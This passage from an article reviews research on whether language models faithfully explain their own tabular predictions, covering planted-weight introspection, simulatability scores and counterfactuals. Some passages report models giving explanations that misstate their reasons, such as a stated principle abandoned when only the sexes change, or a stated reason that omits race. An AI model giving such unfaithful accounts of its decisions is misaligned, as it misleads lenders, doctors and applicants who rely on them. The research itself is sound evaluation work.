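Of the ten features with reported values, grade ranks last for LightGBM and first for all three language models. However, if grade and sub-grade push each prediction in the same direction, their SHAP values can be added, and the combined rating is then the most important feature for all four models. The models rely on the same information but take it from different columns. LightGBM probably relies more on sub-grade because it is more detailed, while a plain letter grade may be easier for a language model to interpret.

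Overlap may also explain a reversed sign. A higher interest rate raises the estimated chance of repayment in LightGBM but lowers it in the language models. Lenders charge riskier borrowers higher rates, so the interest rate and the sub-grade carry much the same information. Once LightGBM has used the sub-grade to account for most of the risk, the remaining effect of the interest rate can be positive or negative.

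Self-reports have the same problem. A language model that names sub-grade as its most important feature has correctly identified the information it uses, but a column-by-column test would count that answer as wrong. SHAP is also unreliable here because it can require the language model to judge an impossible loan, such as one with grade A and sub-grade F3. Treating grade and sub-grade as one feature avoids both problems.

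### Rankings from larger models

Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, tested nine language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-mini, on 15 tabular datasets. They asked each model to rank all the features. For a second ranking, they removed one column at a time from every row and measured how much the model's accuracy dropped. For a third, they computed how strongly each column was associated with the outcome in the data. The table shows rank correlations for GPT-4.1-mini.

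| Table | Stated ranking and the model's own reliance | Stated ranking and the data |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| Breast cancer | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Car evaluation | −0.60 | 0.66 |
| Diabetes | −0.10 | 0.91 |
| Iris | 0.80 | 1.00 |

GPT-4.1-mini's importance scores described the data well but were a poor guide to which features the model itself used. The prompt's wording makes this likely, because it refers to importance "for predicting the target variable". Some smaller models showed the reverse pattern on particular tables. On the diabetes table, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had a correlation of 0.95 with the model's own reliance on the features and −0.29 with the features' importance in the data.

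Measuring reliance by the drop in accuracy when a column is removed can also miss columns that a language model relies on heavily but that don't make its predictions more accurate. On Adult, the drops in accuracy for GPT-4.1-mini had a standard deviation of only 0.01 across columns, so their order may be little more than noise. Measuring how much the predictions change would be a better test.

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) also suggests that the scores come from background knowledge. It studies language models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. When asked how it had scored the features, Claude said it gave positive scores to fields that differ and negative scores to fields that match, and based their size on its knowledge of the subject. This answer is itself a self-report, so it is only weak evidence of how Claude produced the scores.

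In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether language models could identify the attribute that most influenced their own choices. The models, including GPT-5-mini, chose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on four attributes. In the same reply, each model named the attribute that mattered most for its choice. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to earlier choices and used it to infer which attribute had most favoured the chosen option. The regression predicted 80 per cent of new choices, and the named attribute matched the inferred one 61 per cent of the time.

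Chance is much higher than 25 per cent, even with four attributes, because only an attribute on which the chosen option is better makes sense as a reason. If the ratings are random, each option is better on exactly one attribute in about a quarter of the problems, so only one answer makes sense whichever option the model picks. The 314 cases in which the named and inferred attributes differed are more informative. Removing the inferred attribute from the prompt changed the choice in 59 per cent of them, compared with 36 per cent for the named attribute. In these cases, the regression was usually the better guide to the model's behaviour.

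### Planting the weights

All these tests share the problem that a language model's predictions and explanations can both come from common sense. If the model predicts lower risk for people with high incomes and also reports that income lowers the risk, the report is correct, but the model could have produced it without any information about its own predictions.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that common sense can't predict. They invented 100 characters, each of whom repeatedly chooses between two options described by five attributes. Macbeth, for example, is shopping for a condo, and its attributes include floor area and ceiling height. For each character the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100. The character picks the option with the larger sum

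value = *w*₁ × attribute 1 + … + *w*₅ × attribute 5

where the attributes are on a common scale. The researchers then fine-tuned each language model on 50 choices per character, or 5,000 in total. The training data contained the choices but never the weights.

To see what the models had learned, the researchers had them make another 50 choices per character and estimated their weights from those choices with a logistic regression. The estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighted each attribute on a scale from −100 to 100, and averaged ten reports per character.

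The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Common-sense guesses can't explain this result, because Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Over many characters, such guesses have an expected correlation of zero with the planted weights.

Two other shortcuts were possible. Fine-tuning might have left some of the models' original preferences in place, so that a common-sense guess would still be partly right. But when the researchers asked the original models the same questions, the answers correlated with the fine-tuned models' actual weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models might also have inferred the weights from their own earlier choices, but they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation.

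The fine-tuned models therefore had some information about how they made these decisions, but it was far from complete. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the actual weights.

It is less clear how the models produced their reports. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, say the experiment had strong controls, but add, as Plunkett and colleagues do, that the models may be repeating a description of their preferences stored during fine-tuning rather than monitoring their decisions as they make them. An accurate stored description would be just as useful for checking a loan classifier, as long as the classifier stays the same. But if examples in the prompt change how the model weighs income, the description could be out of date.

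### Training models to report their weights

Plunkett and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlation rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation they cite for people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

The "correct" reports contained the planted weights, which differed slightly from the weights the models had learned. The researchers used the planted weights because the differences probably reflect common sense the models retained, and they didn't want the models to improve just by learning to report that.

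A language model used by a bank normally hasn't been trained to use chosen weights, so the researchers also tested preferences they hadn't trained. They added 100 new characters and let the models decide what each one would want. Training on reports about the original characters raised the correlation for the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

This is encouraging, but without randomised weights, the test no longer rules out the possibility that common sense shapes both the choices and the reports. The training may also have taught the model what the question meant. A model asked how heavily it weighted price might answer +90, meaning that price mattered a lot, when the correct answer for someone who dislikes high prices is −90. Examples of correct reports would fix this misunderstanding and raise the correlation without giving the model any more information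 about itself. A useful control would be to train other models on reports in the same format, but about weights they had never learned.

Other researchers have trained models on measurements of the models' own behaviour. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses one-word explanations, where the target is the word with the largest measured influence on the model's prediction. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) has a model answer yes or no to whether a change in the input altered its decision. This training also changes the model, so a label that was right at the start can become wrong. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) suggests that this may do less damage than expected, because models trained on fixed explanations came to describe their current behaviour better than those explanations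 did.

### When accurate reports appear

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the planted-weights experiment on open models so they could follow the training step by step and examine the models' internals. They trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the choices of 100 characters and never on reports of the weights. They measured how well the planted weights correlated with the weights behind the model's choices, and how well the weights behind its choices correlated with the ones it reported. They call the second correlation faithfulness.

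| Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters | Choices match planted weights | Reports match choices |
|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 training steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| After 3,000 training steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model had learned most of the preferences by step 1,000 but couldn't yet report them. Accurate reports appeared later, although nothing in the training rewarded them. In Gemma 4 models with 31 billion parameters, by contrast, either both correlations rose together or faithfulness stayed low, depending on the training settings.

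The smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well as the largest one, but their reports never became accurate. For the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, faithfulness ended up clearly negative. Before training, all but the smallest model had been somewhat faithful, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Training on random preferences changed the choices, but the reports didn't change to match.

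The same thing could happen to a bank or hospital that fine-tunes a small language model on its own records. A model trained on the pneumonia records could learn to predict a lower risk for asthmatics and still report that asthma raises the risk. A doctor relying on that report would miss the pattern they need to find.

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for the cause. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and in the 32-billion-parameter model, the learned preferences were five or six layers earlier at step 3,000 than at step 1,000. They suggest that the parts of the network that put information into words can use the preferences only if they are available early enough. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in the 14-billion-parameter model. Its reports were much more accurate than when they trained every layer. Training only the later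 layers gave faithfulness near zero or below, so the improvement wasn't simply due to training fewer parameters.

Finally, they tried to tell faithful models from unfaithful ones without checking the content of the reports. They took the 32-billion-parameter model at both stages and taught each version the preferences of new characters by training a small set of additional weights. This produced 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose almost equally well, but one had faithfulness above 0.9 and the other below 0.3. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the additional weights contributed to its choices and how much to its reports, then computed the similarity between the two patterns. A similarity of 1 means the parts contribute to choices and reports in the same proportions, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated.

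The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. The faithful models' reports depended more on the same weights as their choices, which suggests that the reports weren't just lucky guesses. But the two groups overlap. If the similarities are roughly normally distributed, a cut-off of 0.2 would misclassify about 30 per cent of the faithful models and 12 per cent of the unfaithful ones.

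Another weakness of the comparison is that all the faithful models came from the later stage of training and all the unfaithful ones from the earlier stage, so the difference might reflect the amount of training rather than faithfulness. Comparing characters within the earlier stage avoids this problem, but the correlation between similarity and faithfulness there was only 0.20. The method is a promising research tool, but a bank couldn't use it to certify a particular model.

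### Why the two lines of work disagree

The studies of financial tables conclude that language models are poor at describing their own predictions, and the studies with planted weights conclude that they can be fairly good at it. The numbers are closer than these conclusions suggest. If weights are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.54 means getting the sign right about 68 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. Gemma got 57 per cent of directions right on the financial tables, where chance is 33 per cent. Correcting both for chance gives

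(0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36 and (0.57 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.36

Gemma, the best of the small models, did about as well on this measure as GPT-4o did before it was trained to report. However, Gemma could have got its score from general knowledge of finance, while general knowledge of condos could not explain GPT-4o's.

Size explains part of the remaining gap. Gemma did better than the other three models tested on the financial tables, and all four had between 3 and 9 billion parameters. In Atkinson and colleagues' experiments, models of about that size failed to report even simple planted preferences. Current frontier models are far larger and might do much better on the same tables.

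The decisions also differ. A character's preferences are five fixed weights, and the models learned to apply them from thousands of examples. A language model that estimates bankruptcy risk from 20 accounting ratios, with no training on the task, may weigh profit differently from one company to the next, so no single number would describe its weighting of profit. The questions differ too, since Plunkett and colleagues asked the models about their own weighting, while the financial studies asked about the task.

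Planting random weights in a language model that assesses loans would ruin it as a classifier. Its user can instead look for features whose measured effect contradicts common sense, such as career length if longer careers raise the estimated risk, and ask the model about those. A correct report on such a feature is much better evidence of self-knowledge than a correct report that high debt raises the risk.

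## Testing explanations by how well they predict the classifier

Most of the tests so far compare scores with another measure of importance, and those measures often give conflicting results. Adding noise to the top-ranked features avoids this problem, but it requires a ranking, so it can't test an explanation written in ordinary sentences. Another kind of test requires neither a reference measure nor a ranking. An observer tries to predict a model's answer on a changed row, with and without seeing the model's explanation of its answer on the original row. If the explanation is faithful, seeing it should make the predictions more accurate.

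Researchers use the term simulatability for how well an explanation helps an observer predict a model's decisions. Suppose a language model refuses a loan and gives high credit utilisation as the main reason. An observer who has read that explanation then sees the same application with lower utilisation and a longer time in the job, and has to predict whether the model will still refuse.

The first observers were people, which made the tests slow and expensive. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) trains a second model with the original model's architecture to act as the observer. More recent studies prompt a language model instead.

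### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the benefit of an explanation as the share of the observer's possible improvement that it delivers. They call this Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict 75 per cent of answers correctly without explanations and 82 per cent with them, then

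NSG = (0.82 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.28

The explanations have removed a net 28 per cent of the errors, since they may also have turned some correct predictions into wrong ones. An NSG of 1 means the observers always predict correctly once they have the explanations, 0 means the explanations don't help, and a negative value means they make the predictions worse.

Dividing by the room for improvement gives the same gain a higher NSG when the observers were already doing well. A gain of seven points gives an NSG of 0.14 if accuracy starts at 50 per cent and 0.70 if it starts at 90. The division also magnifies measurement errors more when the starting accuracy is high. An error of one point in the accuracy with explanations changes the NSG by 0.20 if the starting accuracy is 95 per cent, and by 0.04 if it is 75 per cent.

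NSG works better for comparing explanations of one fixed model than for comparing different models. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training that changes a model's behaviour to fit the rules it states. The training helped even observers who hadn't seen the rules to predict the model, raising their accuracy from 73.0 to 78.5 per cent. That left less for the explanations to add, which lowered the NSG.

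### Results for 18 language models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 language models on seven datasets. Six are ordinary tables on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, staff turnover, income and bank marketing. The seventh is a set of generated dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups of people.

For the six tables, they grouped numbers into bands, such as ages 40 to 50, and paired rows that differed in at most two features. Both rows came from the real table, because artificial edits can produce impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs.

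The 18 language models under test classified each row, explained the answer in prose and listed the most important factors. Five language models, including some of those 18, acted as observers. The table shows the observers' average accuracy for some of the tested models.

| Language model | Without explanation (%) | With explanation (%) | NSG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 |
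| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 |

All 18 models' explanations helped, with NSGs from 11 to 37 per cent. The smallest models scored lowest, but beyond a modest size, NSG showed no clear trend with model size. A model with only 4 billion parameters had the highest NSG.

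The subject mattered more, with NSG averaging 43 per cent on diabetes and 6 per cent on the car dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30 per cent on the dilemmas, so observers would have predicted better by ignoring its explanations.

### Self-explanations and outside explanations

A sensible explanation might help observers even if it is unrelated to how the model reached its answer. To test this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that gave the same answer to the same question. They used the top three models from each family for this comparison.

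| Model family | NSG with own explanations (%) | NSG with outside explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

In every model family, observers predicted a model's answers better from its own explanations than from those of other models, even stronger ones. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation put most weight on her short time at the company, and Claude's on her low pay and junior position given her age and education. In the changed row, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted both of these answers correctly when they had the model's own explanation, and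 got both wrong when they had the other model's.

But the advantage is small. Outside explanations produced 88 to 95 per cent of the gain, so most of what observers learned was not specific to the model they were predicting.

The comparison doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from the model's inputs and outputs. The outside models were given no examples of the other model's behaviour. They were explaining their own answers, which happened to be the same on that row. A fairer comparison would give an outside model a few hundred of the other model's answers before it explains the next one, and its explanation might well do better than the self-explanation.

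### Explanations that mislead every observer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it. The rate ranged from 5.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen model, and was 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2. Some of these observers would presumably have been wrong without the explanation too, so these rates overstate how often the explanation caused the mistake.

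In one of the car dilemmas, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and justified this with a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

To find out which features were linked to misleading explanations, the researchers divided the rate of such explanations when a feature changed by the rate when it didn't. A ratio of 1 means the two rates were the same. The highest ratio they discuss was 1.83, for radiation therapy in the breast cancer table. In the income table, the ratio for education was 1.60 in the paper's figure but about 1.4 in its text, and the ratio for occupation was about 1.3. Race, sex and age all had ratios close to 1.

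The feature with the largest effect isn't always the most misleading. Degree of malignancy had the largest effect on the models' answers about breast cancer, but its ratio was close to 1.

The researchers take these results as a sign that the models struggle to describe how they use complicated features, and are not mainly hiding social bias. This is reasonable on average, but individual explanations may still hide bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a white, never-married woman in an executive job and named her occupation as the main reason. It reversed the prediction when her race was changed to black and her marital status to divorced, although its explanation had mentioned neither feature. Both changed at once, so the example doesn't show which one was responsible.

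### Why better predictions don't prove the stated reason

A high NSG shows that an explanation helps predict the model, but not that the reasons it gives caused the model's answer, because predictions can improve in other ways.

The explanations may have helped by making the observers less likely to predict changes that didn't happen. In cases where the model's answer stayed the same, observers wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39 per cent of the time without explanations and 12 to 20 per cent with them. Any text that made the observers more cautious about predicting a change would have removed some of these errors, whatever reasons it gave. Explanations helped better observers less. They raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 65.0 to 76.9 per cent (an NSG of 34 per cent) and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4 to 84.2 per cent (an NSG of 23 per cent). It would help to compare these accuracies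 with that of a simple rule that always predicts no change.

Correlated features can also make a wrong explanation look right. Suppose a language model bases its loan decisions on employment length but gives income as the reason. In real records, people with longer careers tend to earn more, so an observer who believes the explanation will often predict the model's decisions correctly. Only pairs in which one feature changes and the other stays fixed can expose the mistake. Mayne, Kang and colleagues fairly criticise tests that change a single feature for missing interactions, but such tests are better at identifying which feature caused a decision.

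Observers may also ignore the explanation and solve the task themselves. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied this with text classifiers for tasks such as sorting biographies by occupation and reviews by sentiment. They chose texts so that each classifier was wrong on half of them, which meant an observer who always gave the true class would match the classifier 50 per cent of the time. On several datasets, language models that knew nothing about the classifier except the names of its classes matched it more than 70 per cent of the time, so they must have reproduced at least 40 per cent of its mistakes. Word-importance scores from LIME, written reasons and descriptions of the classifier's internal concepts each raised the match rate only slightly.

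Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" stopped the observers from using this shortcut, but the best-scoring explanation was then one that only revealed which class each label stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend including this explanation as a baseline, using several observers, and testing on more of the classifier's errors. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses simulatability to train models to give more faithful reasoning, and it similarly selects cases where the observer would not expect the model's answer.

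Finally, the explanations in the study of 18 models are prose with a list of factors. They can express things that a column of numbers can't, such as that low pay matters more for someone with a degree. So even if a model's prose explanations have a good NSG, the importance scores it gives, such as −6 for employment length, may still be inaccurate.

### Asking for a change that would flip the prediction

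A language model can also be asked to predict its own decisions. After it refuses a loan, the applicant can ask what would have to change for it to approve. The answer is a self-generated counterfactual, and anyone can check it by submitting the changed application in a new conversation.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven language models on this task, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They built three small artificial tables with two to four features each, and included every combination of values. The income table, for example, has 80 ages and 24 levels of education, so 1,920 rows. They collected each model's prediction for every row, which let them find the smallest change that would flip any prediction.

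They used two prompts to ask for counterfactuals. In the first, they asked for any change that would flip the prediction. In the second, they asked for the smallest such change and explained how to measure its size. The table averages their results over the seven models. Overshoot is how much further a successful change went than necessary, as a percentage of the largest possible distance between two rows.

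| Table | Any change: flipped (%) | Any change: overshoot (%) | Smallest change: flipped (%) | Smallest change: overshoot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97 | 13 | 36 | 2 |
| House prices | 96 | 36 | 20 | 3 |
| Heart disease | 98 | 36 | 27 | 2 |

When the models could make any change, they nearly always flipped the prediction, but the changes were huge. When asked what would bring a house above $1.5 million, o3 answered 46 per cent of the time with the largest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The answer is correct, but the owner learns almost nothing from it about how the model values houses.

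When the models had to make the smallest change that would flip the classifier's prediction, the change was usually too small. On the income table, the share of successful flips fell from 97 to 36 per cent. These answers are more dangerous because they look precise. An applicant could work for a year to reach the suggested debt ratio and still be refused.

The researchers ruled out two simple explanations for the failures. Unstable predictions weren't the cause, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income table, where 91 per cent of its failed changes also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. The distance measure wasn't too hard either, since the reasoning models picked the closest of four rows at least 98 per cent of the time.

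A better clue came from 30 samples of a DeepSeek model's written reasoning. The model compared the sizes of possible changes correctly but never tried to predict its own answer to the changed row. It often wrote as if some other model made the decision. But telling it to predict its own answers raised the share of successful flips on house prices only from 21 to 23 per cent.

### Why a model can pass one test and fail the other

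These results and the gains in the study of 18 models come from tests that require different knowledge, so they don't necessarily conflict. An observer can often predict the classifier's yes or no answer from the direction and rough importance of each feature. Finding the smallest change that flips the answer also requires knowing how far the row is from the cut-off.

In the invented loan classifier, suppose the lender refuses anyone with log-odds above 0, and an applicant has log-odds of 1.0. Utilisation has a weight of 1.5, so the applicant needs to lower it by 1.0/1.5, or 0.67 standard deviations. Someone who knows all the weights exactly but thinks the applicant's log-odds are 0.4 will recommend a reduction of only 0.27 standard deviations, which leaves the log-odds at 0.6 and the applicant still refused. Yet the same person would correctly predict that a large fall in utilisation leads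 to approval.

The two tests also have different standards for success. An explanation gets a positive NSG if it makes observers somewhat more accurate, even if they still get nearly a fifth of their predictions wrong, whereas a counterfactual either flips the prediction or doesn't. The NSG study also used newer models, which may be better at finding the smallest change that flips a prediction. Researchers could check this by running both tests on the same models.

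A lender can find the cut-off by running the classifier instead of relying on the language model's guess. If lowering utilisation steadily lowers the estimated risk, the lender can try the midpoint of the possible range, keep the half that contains the cut-off, and repeat. Seven runs narrow the cut-off's location to less than 1 per cent of the range.

### The case against faithfulness tests

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that self-explanations are highly plausible, but that their faithfulness is doubtful and current tests can't settle the question. They propose giving more weight to whether explanations help people make good decisions. Their opinion paper reports no experiments, but other researchers' experiments are relevant to most of its objections.

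They argue that a language model has no access to the process that produced its answer, so its explanation is unlikely to be real introspection. The planted-weight experiments are evidence against the strong form of this claim, because GPT-4o reported random preferences that it couldn't have guessed from common sense. It is still unclear how it did this.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, which makes a single run weak evidence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured this effect for two models by calculating the NSG of an ideal observer who always predicts the model's most common answer. This maximum was 78 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual NSGs were about 35 per cent. Inconsistent answers therefore account for roughly a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and a seventh of Gemma's.

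Another objection is that small changes in wording can alter a language model's answers. The NSG of Qwen3-32B stayed between 26 and 30 per cent whether the prompt addressed the model as a general assistant, a professional or a specialist. This is reassuring, but the test covered only one model and three datasets, and it didn't include the changes in spacing and punctuation that Herrewijnen and colleagues mention.

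Herrewijnen and colleagues' objections to altered inputs apply mainly to tests that delete words from a text. Such tests can produce unnatural sentences, and they treat each word's contribution as independent. Using pairs of real table rows avoids unnatural inputs, and an observer can account for interactions between features. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a language model may ignore the input and answer from background knowledge. A simulatability test can detect this, because an explanation that cites an ignored feature will lead observers to expect changes that don't happen. The paper sets simulatability aside in a footnote, so its objections to current tests don't really address this one.

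One valid objection is that asking for an explanation can change the answer, so a test that always asks for both a probability and an explanation measures a slightly different system from one that gives only a probability. Lenders should run the test with the prompt they use in practice.

Explanations judged by their usefulness must still be faithful, and Herrewijnen and colleagues agree that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Usefulness also has to be tested. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, had language models write fluent accounts of SHAP values for forecasts of a household's electricity use. They then distorted some of the inputs and asked language models to judge which forecasts were unreliable. Although the accounts described the SHAP values faithfully, the judges caught only 15 per cent of the bad forecasts with them, compared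 with 30 per cent without them. People might react differently.

### Applying the test to numeric scores

Few studies have tested whether numeric importance scores help an observer predict the classifier's output, and none of the studies below tests scores that a language model wrote for tabular data.

Lukassen and colleagues came closest to this kind of test with SHAP values. In one experiment, they changed the three most important inputs to a forecast and asked two language models whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. The language models were right 53 per cent of the time with SHAP values and 58 per cent when they also had a written account, a difference that could easily be chance. Always answering "rise" would have scored 47 per cent. The experiment can't show whether the SHAP values helped, because the language models were never tested without them.

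In another of their experiments, which does have that condition, observers were 36 per cent accurate without SHAP values and 38 per cent accurate with them. But the observers had to guess the size of the forecast's error, which SHAP values don't measure.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) wrote out as sentences the importance scores for models that answer questions about a passage. Telling the observer which sentence of the passage mattered most raised its accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points, while telling it which word mattered most changed its accuracy by about one point at most, in either direction. A column name such as "debt ratio" means more by itself than a single word from a passage, so importance scores may help the observer more on tables.

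*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) replaces the observer with a simple algorithm. Its method, AXE, takes the top few features in a row's explanation and finds the rows with the most similar values on those features. It then uses the classifier's outputs on those rows to predict its output on the explained row. An explanation scores higher when these predictions are more accurate. A follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), stresses that the target is the classifier's output, not the true outcome.

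For the invented loan classifier, suppose half of all applicants are above the cut-off and there are plenty of similar rows to compare. Using only the top feature, AXE would predict about 80 per cent of decisions correctly if that feature were utilisation, the correct choice, and 59 per cent if it were debt ratio, the language model's choice. A randomly chosen feature would average 64 per cent. But AXE ignores signs, and it gives credit to a column the classifier doesn't use if that column is correlated with one it does use.

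A direct test would give the observer the scores themselves. Suppose all four loan features change by random, independent amounts of similar size, and the observer must predict whether the risk rises or falls. The observer multiplies each change by its score and adds the results. If the changes are normally distributed, the share of correct predictions is

accuracy = 1 − arccos(*r*) / π

where *r* is the sum of score × weight over the four features, divided by the square root of (sum of squared scores × sum of squared weights). For the language model's scores of +5, −8, +9 and −6, *r* is 0.74 and the accuracy is 77 per cent.

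The scores rank the features worse than chance, so the apparently good result comes entirely from their signs. An observer who guesses the same signs from the column names and treats all four features as equally important predicts the classifier correctly 80 per cent of the time. Compared with that observer, the scores have an NSG of (0.77 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or about −0.15.

The sizes of the scores matter most when features move the prediction in opposite directions. If utilisation falls by one standard deviation and debt ratio rises by one, the classifier's log-odds fall by 1.0, but the language model's scores add up to +4 and predict a higher risk. Guessing the signs by common sense would help little on a test made up of such rows.

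## What expert reviewers can correct

A lender that doesn't trust a language model's importance scores may ask an experienced loan officer to check them. Before changing anything, the officer has to know whether the scores should describe the world or the lender's classifier, because an edit that makes them more accurate about one can make them less accurate about the other.

If the scores describe the world, the loan officer's experience is relevant evidence, though repayment records can outweigh it. Someone who has watched thousands of loans may know that a long time in one job predicts little about whether a seasonal worker will repay.

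If the scores describe the classifier, a loan officer's experience helps correct them only where the classifier has learned the same things as the officer. The pneumonia regression gave asthma a negative weight. A lung specialist correcting its scores would probably have made asthma's score positive. That would have made a true description of the regression false and hidden a clue that something was wrong. The specialist would be right to object to the weight, but the remedy is to change the regression, and the score should stay negative until someone does.

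### Which errors a reviewer can find

The table sorts five common errors by what it takes to find them when the scores are meant to describe a classifier.

| Error | Can domain knowledge find it? | Can test results find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | No, it may even mislead | Yes |
| Misread column or coding | Yes, with the lender's documentation | They may look odd, but don't explain why |
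| Double-counted columns | It can find the overlap | They show the combined effect |
| Invented reason | Only if it misstates a fact | Only if it implies a testable prediction |
| Wrong size | No | Yes, once the scale has a definition |

The wrong direction of effect is the easiest error to test for. The analyst raises one feature's value in some real applications and records whether the estimated risk goes up or down. The applications should have different starting values, since the risk can be higher at both extremes of a feature such as blood pressure.

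Correcting a misread column requires someone who knows the records. For example, in a lender's "payment history" column, 0 might mean a clean record and 4 serious arrears. A language model that misreads a high number as a good history will give the column a negative score. A test will show that the classifier's risk estimate rises with the number, but an analyst who has made the same mistake may conclude that the classifier penalises reliable customers. A loan officer who has filled in the form can quickly correct the mistake. Leaked labels also require this knowledge of the records. A test can show that the classifier relies heavily on the date of last contact, but only someone who knows when staff fill in that column can see why this is a problem.

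A loan officer will also recognise that a loan's sub-grade contains its grade. If a language model scores both at 8, a reader may add the scores and think that the rating matters twice as much as it does. The officer can't tell from domain knowledge how the classifier divides its reliance between the two columns, but an analyst can measure their joint effect by changing both at once to another combination that occurs in the records.

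Invented reasons are the hardest to deal with. The loan classifier multiplies employment length by zero, so a remark that short employment "suggests a lack of commitment" doesn't describe anything the classifier does. Some reasons imply a prediction that an analyst can test. For example, if a reason implies that short employment should matter less for applicants with a high income, the analyst can test this by changing both values. If a reason implies no prediction, neither experts nor tests can show that it is wrong, and the reviewer should delete it.

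Few loan officers could say from experience whether credit utilisation moves a classifier's estimate three times as much as debt ratio does. Testing the classifier answers this directly, but a language model's importance score of 9 has no unit, so the reviewer first needs a definition of what the scores measure. One option is the change in log-odds when a feature rises by one standard deviation, rescaled so that the largest score is 10.

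### Two reviewers of the loan scores

In the invented loan example, the language model's scores are +5 for utilisation, −8 for income, +9 for debt ratio and −6 for employment length. The classifier's weights for the same features are 1.5, −1.0, 0.5 and 0. Cosine similarity compares the two lists while ignoring their scale. This similarity is the *r* in the earlier formula for how often an observer with these scores would correctly predict whether the risk rises or falls. It equals 1 when the scores are proportional to the weights and −1 when they are proportional with every sign reversed.

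The first reviewer sees test results before editing the scores. An analyst took an applicant with an estimated risk of 50 per cent and raised each feature in turn by one standard deviation. The estimate rose to 82 per cent for utilisation and 62 per cent for debt ratio, fell to 27 per cent for income, and stayed at 50 per cent for employment length. The reviewer raises the score for utilisation to 9 and sets the score for employment length to 0.

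The second reviewer sees no results and relies on years of watching borrowers become overwhelmed by debt. This reviewer raises the score for debt ratio to 10. They also lower the score for utilisation to 3 because they believe people often run up their credit cards for harmless reasons.

| Scores | Utilisation | Income | Debt ratio | Employment length | Cosine similarity | Changes in risk predicted correctly |
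|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | +5 | −8 | +9 | −6 | 0.74 | 77% |
| First reviewer | +9 | −8 | +9 | 0 | 0.92 | 88% |
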